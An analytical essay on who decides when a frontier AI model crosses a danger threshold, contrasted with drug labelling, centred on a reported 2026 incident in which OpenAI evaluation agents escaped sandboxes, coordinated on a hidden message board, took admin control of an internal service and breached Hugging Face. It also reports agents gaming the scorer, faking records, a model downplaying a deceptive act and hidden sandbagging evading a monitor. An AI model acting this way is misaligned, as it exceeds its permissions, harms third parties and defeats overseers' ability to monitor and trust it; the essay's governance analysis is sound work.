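# Who decides that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold after an unexpected incident

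## How AI risk tiers and drug warnings are assigned

The companies that build the most capable AI models rate the danger of those models themselves. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, which sets out the abilities it counts as dangerous, how it will test for them, what safeguards it will add and who signs off. The company uses these rules to place each model in a risk tier. A model in a higher tier needs more protection before release, and in the highest tier the developer may have to stop building it.

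Developers usually make a tier decision, the formal act of assigning or changing a tier, shortly before a release and based on their own tests. Models sometimes then do things that nothing in the tests suggested. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. An unplanned event like this, in training, testing or use, is an incident if it bears on what a model can or will do. An incident may mean that the tier was too low. The company that chose the tier usually decides whether it was, and that company would also bear the burden of a higher one. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because some side effects are discovered only after a regulator has approved a drug and many people have taken it.

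### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold separates each tier from the next. It is a written description of what a model can do, and when a model meets it, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most developers use thresholds in much the same way. The company describes the dangerous ability, tests the model, and compares the results with the description.

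Developers tie safeguards to a model's abilities mainly because weak models are safe by virtue of being weak. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that, until recently, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release. Once a model can do serious damage, that confidence has to come from safeguards instead. Safeguards also take time to build, and a company that waits until a dangerous model exists before deciding what to do about it will decide under pressure to release it. Anthropic, which published its first framework in 2023, tried to address this by making a commitment in advance. The research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

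OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. High is for abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical is for abilities that open a new route to such harm "with no ready precedent".

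In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model, equipped with tools but working without human help, can break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" by developing its own working zero-day exploits, "of all severity levels". Zero-day exploits are ways to break into software through flaws its makers do not yet know about. The second is that, when a person gives the model "only a high level desired goal", it can plan a "novel" kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

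OpenAI does not define "many", "hardened" or "novel" in the framework, so people can disagree about whether a particular break-in meets a threshold. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Whether a real attack points to High or to Critical can therefore depend on how strong the victim's defenses were and how original the method was, and experts can dispute both in good faith.

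The two tiers impose very different requirements. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. For cybersecurity, that means protection against misuse by outside users and, before large-scale use inside the company, protection against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI must also have security controls against theft of the model. At Critical, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical-level safeguards would look like, so the policy for that tier was to "halt further development" until it had. The halt appears severe, but OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending it.

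To determine whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests with warning scores it sets in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The determination also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the scores alone don't decide it. OpenAI says it treats any one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, which implies that a tier can be too low when it is assigned.

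### Who decides on paper

At OpenAI, the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as testing by outside experts. It then recommends what to do, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary".

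The advisory group has limited power over OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms, selects its chair, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". The first check from outside management is therefore the board's committee, which can review a tier decision but doesn't have to.

Anthropic has changed its arrangement more than once. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, still lists capability thresholds, but now separates what the company plans to do at each one from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. The main instrument is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Internal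 experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors, only after making these decisions.

However, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The trust can also call for an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. The reviewers publish their disagreements but cannot overrule the company.

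Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cybersecurity level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale". Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually center on safeguards, but it may also include moving the alert threshold if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level.

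An alarm that a company can reset itself is still useful because it forces someone to look. It matters a good deal who looks, and Google is vague about this. External releases wait for a decision by "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not name. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the governance section "thin", and the framework relies on internal judgment with little accountability to anyone outside the company.

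### What the frameworks require after an incident

None of the three documents contains a clause that requires the developer to reassess a model's tier after an incident. Each has something nearby.

OpenAI promises that if it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, makes a similar commitment. Such a review takes the model's risk tier as given, so it can find that the safeguards around a High model are too weak without anyone asking whether the model belongs in that tier. OpenAI also has a fast track for urgent cases, such as "a change in our understanding of model safety", but it is optional and only speeds a report through the Safety Advisory Group. The framework applies again to new deployments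 and to significant changes in how people can use an existing model, but an incident alone doesn't count as either.

Google comes closest to naming the problem. It writes that its risk assessments, safeguards and safety cases (structured arguments that a risk is acceptable) "may be updated" after it monitors a model in use. It specifically mentions information about incidents, but its wording doesn't require an update.

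Anthropic publishes an extra analysis of a single model between Risk Reports when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or when it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks well above those it has already analyzed in public. In the second case, it has 30 days from the determination to publish. An incident might well prompt that determination, but does not itself start the 30 days. Each Risk Report must also look back at certain internal deployments and discuss whether the decisions still appear reasonable given what has been learned since. This review may come months after an incident.

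OpenAI (2026) makes a firmer commitment in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it added in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, though it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to carrying out a risk assessment and updating its report on the model, "as appropriate", if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. It gives a serious incident as one example of such grounds, but OpenAI still judges whether they exist.

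After the July intrusion, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. In late September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines that cover the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to codify these guidelines.

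### Rule-in and rule-out standards

Whether an incident raises a model's risk tier depends on the burden of proof as well as on who decides. Under a rule-in standard, the developer raises the tier only when the evidence shows that the model meets the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, the developer raises the tier whenever it cannot exclude the possibility that the model meets the threshold.

OpenAI used both rule-out and rule-in reasoning for its model Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and it imposed extra monitoring on that basis. On September 1, after more tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model "meets" the Critical threshold.

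The difference between rule-out and rule-in matters most just after an incident. An incident seldom proves that a model has the full ability a threshold describes, but it can easily create a doubt that the developer cannot dispel. That doubt is enough to raise the model's tier under rule-out, while under rule-in the model keeps its tier during the investigation.

A developer that applies the rule-out standard strictly will also end up restricting models that turn out to be harmless, because doubt becomes very hard to eliminate as models approach a threshold. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February 2026 that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out one of its thresholds, for AI that automates AI research. It still determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, while admitting that such assessments were more subjective than it would like. OpenAI had seen the same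 trend a few months earlier. On a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard hacking test, its GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High, which was sensible but did not itself assign any model to that tier.

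OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not bind the company to either standard and leaves the matter to "holistic judgment". In its governance framework, OpenAI reports that out of "an abundance of caution" it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they were. A company can drop such a practice more easily than a written rule. Google did write a rule-out standard into one of its lower thresholds, which covers a model's ability to evade basic oversight. A model meets that threshold when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

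### Labels, boxed warnings and withdrawal

Every prescription drug on the US market has a label, a long document mainly for doctors that describes the drug's uses, doses and risks. The manufacturer drafts the label, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, approves it together with the drug. The most prominent warning on a label is the boxed warning, which appears in a box near the top and generally concerns a risk of death or serious injury. A drug with a boxed warning stays on sale, and doctors may still prescribe it.

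Withdrawal goes further, because the maker or the regulator removes the drug from the market. Often the maker acts first, sometimes because the regulator has asked it to. The FDA can also withdraw its approval of a drug or require a label change even if the maker objects, though the law sets standards and procedures for both actions and they can take a long time. The maker can usually strengthen a warning before the FDA has approved the new wording, but it needs the agency's approval to weaken one.

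New evidence can overturn both an AI model's risk tier and a drug's label. In each case, someone decides whether to reopen the classification after an unexpected incident, and someone decides whether to confirm or change it. For a US drug, either the maker or the FDA can reopen the classification, but confirming or changing it generally requires the FDA's agreement. Under the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google frameworks, the developer makes both decisions.

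## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intrusion grew out of a test of how well OpenAI's models can hack. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an AI agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a command line. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are sealed virtual computers with no direct internet access. It also switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with attacks, to see the most the models could do.

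Agents running on two models got out. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High for cybersecurity. The other was a research model that OpenAI has not named and never meant to release. In its August 26 technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The company attributes most of the intrusion to that model.

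### Decisions from May to July

The trouble started weeks earlier, in training, when some agents couldn't finish their tasks because they couldn't reach the files they needed. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied all of them with software packages. The first request for help appeared on May 12. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the service as a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission.

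The team's observations do not seem to have reached the people who later needed them. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a breach in early July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights in the service the day before the alert and kept them for another week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June 27 alert and the May observation among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

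On July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down. Staff investigated the next day and found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. This time they took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known routes in and told the vendor about a flaw it had not known of. On July 7 OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight (UTC), and by the end of July 8 they had a new message board.

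That restart was probably the most damaging decision in the sequence, since the attack on Hugging Face came out of the evaluations that followed. OpenAI had treated the July 5 finding as a software flaw and patched it. But the finding was also evidence about the model, whose agents had discovered a previously unknown flaw and used it to take over a service they were only supposed to download from. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone asked then whether the model belonged in a higher tier.

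On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet, and posted them for the other agents. From July 11 to July 13 agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

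Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alarm on July 19 was about agents that had turned back to its systems and were taking over a research cluster, not about the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. According to Fortune (2026), the company had not known about the hack for a week.

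The two accounts that OpenAI published on August 26 differ on how far the company was at fault. The technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". The blog post is more accurate, because staff had looked at the activity on June 27 and let it continue.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for stopping an evaluation. When a severe alert comes in, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised to settle who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, but its list does not include who may reconsider a model's tier.

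### The Critical threshold, phrase by phrase

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical tier. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework led to the same conclusion, because the agents had worked unaided over a weekend, tried one line of attack after another and chained several zero-day exploits together. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, "OpenAI needs to say much more" about how the threshold works.

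OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the tier. All three experts spoke a month before the technical report came out, so the wording is worth rereading in light of the fuller record.

A model crosses the threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The first concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and two of its elements are easy to establish. The exploits had to work without human intervention, and nobody at OpenAI directed the attack or knew about it. They also had to be zero-days. OpenAI's timeline labels two of the exploits used on Hugging Face as zero-days, and the technical report describes others in the package service.

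The phrase "of all severity levels" is harder to apply. Johnston said it was unclear whether the exploits in this attack would qualify, and that a model might have to demonstrate something more serious, such as an exploit that gives control of an operating system's kernel, the core that governs the rest of the machine. The technical report partly supports him. Agents did exploit a kernel flaw inside OpenAI on July 19, but the flaw was already public and they adapted an existing exploit. However, the new flaws they found at Hugging Face let them run commands on another company's servers, and security teams usually rate such flaws near the top of the severity scale.

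It is harder still to show that the incident involved "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the case for it is incomplete. OpenAI more or less conceded that the systems were hardened when it wrote that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". But the agents started with credentials that anyone could have found, and one of the systems they passed through, a customer's test application on the cloud provider Modal, did not require a login. "Many" is also doubtful, since the new flaws opened up the systems of only two organizations, OpenAI and Hugging Face. AI developers rely heavily on Hugging Face, but it does not qualify as "critical" if OpenAI means systems like power grids or hospital networks.

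It is much better on the second criterion, which covers novel attacks carried out from start to finish given only a high-level goal. The agents were given less than that, since their instructions were to exploit one program through one flaw. They worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold something useful, found a way in and kept going for three days. Johnston's worry about severity doesn't apply here, because the phrase appears only in the first criterion.

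A skeptic can still dispute "novel", and could argue that the attacker was new but its methods were not. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and added that advanced models can discover new attack paths in real systems without seeing the source code. In the technical report, OpenAI called it the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorization. But OpenAI also wrote there that such collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and likened their behavior to that of ordinary coordinated attackers.

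That seems a weak reason to keep a model out of the top tier. Hundreds of agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to, which looks like the unprecedented route to severe harm that the tier is meant for, even if a human hacker would recognize each step. Still, OpenAI could defend the narrower reading because "novel" is undefined.

OpenAI could reasonably have said in July that the evidence fell short under a rule-in standard. Under a rule-out standard, it is hard to see how the research model could have stayed out of the Critical tier, because the intrusion itself created clear doubt about the second criterion. OpenAI applied rule-out reasoning to Astra, the next model it planned to release, 17 days after it disclosed the intrusion.

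### One model or 1,200 agents

Both criteria describe what a model can do, but the attack was carried out by many agents working together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on Sol. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the group something.

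OpenAI could therefore say that no single agent had the ability in question. METR found that the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if it ran for a long time. OpenAI also wrote that pooling their work let the agents do much more than one might achieve alone.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. METR cautioned that it had not tested how difficult the milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them. Most of the milestones it lists also concern efforts to trick the evaluation's scoring program, not the break-in at Hugging Face. In the break-in, individual copies of the research model took the decisive steps, though they drew on what other agents had posted, and hundreds of agents then followed them. One found the credentials and then the first way to make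 a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Another was the first to run commands on the servers.

A more basic problem with the objection is that anybody who has a model and enough computing power can run a thousand copies of it. The crowd consisted almost entirely of copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate. The Critical criteria set no limit on the number of copies or on the computing budget. If a tier is meant to show developers how much damage a model could do once it gets loose or someone steals it, the tier should depend on what copies of the model can do together.

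OpenAI's tests were not set up to measure that, because ExploitGym agents were meant to work alone. Anyone who based a tier decision only on the scores would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about that check, and OpenAI reports that the effort did not improve their results.

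One Sol agent reproduced an exploit against Hugging Face and ran code on another Hugging Face server, but the company's controls blocked the agent's attempts to go further. On August 7, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed Sol at High, not Critical. It did not mention any reassessment since the intrusion.

### The argument from production safeguards

On September 1, OpenAI gave a reply that does not depend on the wording of the threshold. It wrote that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the incident. According to the technical report, filters would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. Using the instructions and software of the public version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its former level. A second model that reviews risky actions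 would have caught most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked.

OpenAI ran these experiments itself, knowing what to look for, and called them preliminary. METR did not examine the question, but thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. So the claim may well be right, and it is reassuring for people who use Sol.

If a model attacks things less often when told to stay within bounds, that does not lower its tier, because the threshold describes what the model can do. The instruction changes the model's inclinations but leaves its ability to attack the same, and OpenAI turned the safeguards off to measure that ability. Safeguards enter the framework only after the tier is set. Otherwise, a developer could use good safeguards to lower the tier and avoid the rules that require them.

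The reply also counts against OpenAI in one respect, because the Critical tier requires safeguards during development as well, and the research model was in development without the protections that OpenAI says could have stopped the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

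### A tier that OpenAI has not published

On July 28 OpenAI updated its first disclosure to promise that, after completing its investigation, it would review the matter with the board's Safety and Security Committee and with the Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework". Those bodies would handle a tier decision, so an outsider could reasonably have expected one.

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which the two bodies were supposed to use to judge the incident. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the intrusion, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

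In its technical report, published on August 26, OpenAI says that its remedies and the wider investigation "have been subject to review" through its safety governance processes, and it explains what the two bodies do. OpenAI does not say whether anyone asked them about the research model's tier or, if so, what they concluded.

OpenAI's announcements about a different model, Astra, give the closest available answer to whether it considered the research model Critical. On September 1 it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", and two days later its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level". If Astra was the first, OpenAI did not consider the research model Critical. Fortune reported the claim more narrowly, describing Astra as the first model OpenAI plans to release that meets the threshold, which would mean an unreleased model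 could have met it earlier. OpenAI's own wording does not limit the claim to models it plans to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a tier for the research model since then. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) covered a new company publication on the safeguards OpenAI had added since July, including wider monitoring and limits on internet access.

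OpenAI has consistently treated the intrusion and the evidence about Astra as separate matters, and on August 18 it introduced the evidence about Astra with the words "and, separately." Astra took no part in the intrusion, but the two matters are not entirely separate. On July 19 another internal model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

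OpenAI also described the two cases in similar terms. After the intrusion, it wrote that its models in general, without sufficient safeguards, "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". It said it rated Astra Critical because the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" with nobody guiding each step. "Many well-protected" is a higher bar than "multiple", but OpenAI has not explained why the research model fell short of it.

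A Critical label might not have changed OpenAI's response. OpenAI shut down the research model's workloads by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. It then encrypted the model and restricted access to it. OpenAI deserves credit for doing roughly what the framework requires at the Critical tier without having made a tier decision.

But a company that chooses a halt can also end it on its own terms. A Critical rating would have tied the restart to a published standard and forced OpenAI to consider which other models in development were equally capable. The lockdown also has an effect that OpenAI may not have intended: nobody can run the model to carry out the tests that might settle which tier it belonged in.

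### The METR and Redwood investigation

Three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examined the evidence at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The visit was planned for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board.

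OpenAI said at first that the models were trying to get the test solutions. METR's access allowed it to find that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Its investigation also produced the figures for how many agents took part, on which the argument about one model or many depends.

METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behavior. Six of these resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. None of them concerns the Critical threshold, and a verdict on the tier was outside the investigation's scope. The agreement explicitly excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards,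 the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI also set the dates the review covered, June 26 to July 13. That period excludes the May 26 observation and everything that happened inside OpenAI's systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It includes the June 27 alert, but nearly all the material the researchers reviewed was from July 7 or later. How OpenAI's staff responded was also not one of the seven questions. OpenAI's own account is the public's only source on the decisions that let the intrusion happen.

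Even with a wider remit, the researchers would have struggled to judge the tier. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had already locked away. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out, and they found that it had made a plainly deceptive act sound innocent. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records faked by the agents under investigation, though as far as the researchers could tell, this happened only in small experiments.

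METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the removals did not affect anything important to its conclusions. One removal it flagged concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, information that anyone assessing the model's tier would want.

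METR disclosed an important limitation of its report in a footnote. It wrote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew the report might discourage them from inviting investigators in the future. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive findings. Few organizations would admit this, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust. Still, the only independent account of the incident's central days comes from people who had a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. The attorney general of Alabama, who according to Axios subpoenaed OpenAI in the week the report appeared, does not need a company's invitation to investigate.

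## Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical

In the first week of August 2026, OpenAI tested the coding and hacking abilities of its next model, Astra, and gathered expert assessments. On the night of August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical-tier capability, and it said so publicly the next day. It had still not given a tier for the research model behind most of the July intrusion.

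Astra took no part in the intrusion, and OpenAI cited no other incident involving it. The company's first Critical rating rested on tests.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Because of the doubt it announced on August 7, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model. Its new rules already required automated monitoring when any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluations. For Astra, OpenAI extended this requirement to all tool use.

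OpenAI took on many of the burdens of a Critical model while it was still testing whether it had one, which is how a rule-out standard is supposed to work. If the tests had ruled out a Critical rating, the company would have lost some research time.

On September 1 OpenAI switched to rule-in language and wrote that Astra met the threshold. It added in the same post that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", and it released the model two days later. The public therefore learned at the same time that Astra was in the top tier and that OpenAI had cleared it for release. The confirmed rating seems to have changed little inside the company, because the stricter rules had applied since August 7.

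The rating had a more visible effect on customers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that only a small group of "alpha testers" would have full access to the model's hacking abilities at first. The group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its program for vetted defenders.

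According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the restricted standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%.

### What the tests measured

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is OpenAI's most striking result but also its weakest evidence. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward turning each into a working attack. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

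However, many of these flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but got in using a different one from its training data. OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the score.

The company therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol at running its own code, and it used much less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

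Both benchmarks mainly measure skill with flaws that someone else has already found. The Critical threshold requires more, so the expert-led work is the main evidence. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and tested it on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

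After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours, again using flaws it had found itself.

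In these tests, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents, which are additional agents that take on parts of a task. So when the company rated Astra, it counted what a team of agents could do. This weakens an argument OpenAI could make about July, that no single agent had the ability the threshold describes.

Results from outside testing were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges against real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found new flaws in a browser engine, a mobile device and a widely used database. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

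OpenAI does not say which of the two Critical criteria Astra met, although its summary closely follows the first, on zero-day exploits. On a strict reading, one browser and one operating system might not amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI seems to have read the criterion broadly, which was cautious. The same broad reading would have made it easier to rate the research model Critical in July, when the main gaps in the evidence also concerned the words "many" and "hardened".

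Tests may also become less reliable for deciding tiers. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, and its high hacking scores are hard to explain as deliberate underperformance. But when a model can hide underperformance, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, so its behavior outside tests becomes more important as evidence.

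### What OpenAI paused

Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It never stopped all work on Astra, but it did stop several kinds of work for different lengths of time, including some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
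|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July intrusion | Case by case |
| Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including Astra | After the July intrusion | After two weeks |
| Astra work below the new security requirements | August 7 | As each workload met them |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before August 18 | August 28 |
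| Some smaller experimental training runs | Before September 1 | Still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI can argue that this satisfied the framework, but only under a rule-in standard. Under that standard, the condition for a halt no longer held by the time OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, because it had written its new requirements and was applying them. If the doubt on August 7 was enough to make Astra a Critical model, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had specified the safeguards. But on August 18 it was still defining some of its requirements, while Astra training and evaluations that met the existing ones continued.

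The restart on August 28 is harder to defend. OpenAI resumed the run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before telling the public that Astra was Critical. It decided for itself that the new protections were good enough. None of its announcements about Astra gives a general standard for Critical safeguards that an outsider could use to check that decision.

If the experts who thought in July that the research model looked Critical were right, OpenAI's duty to halt began then, and the company should not have needed test results from another model to recognize it. OpenAI did pause some work after the intrusion, so it did not wait for Astra before slowing down. In early August, before the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra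 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI has given different accounts of how much it paused in July. A spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", while the company's post mentions only "certain frontier training". OpenAI says it needed the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. According to Axios, it also told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach. That explanation is plausible, but it also lets OpenAI treat the pause as its own choice, separate from the question of whether the intrusion had revealed a Critical model.

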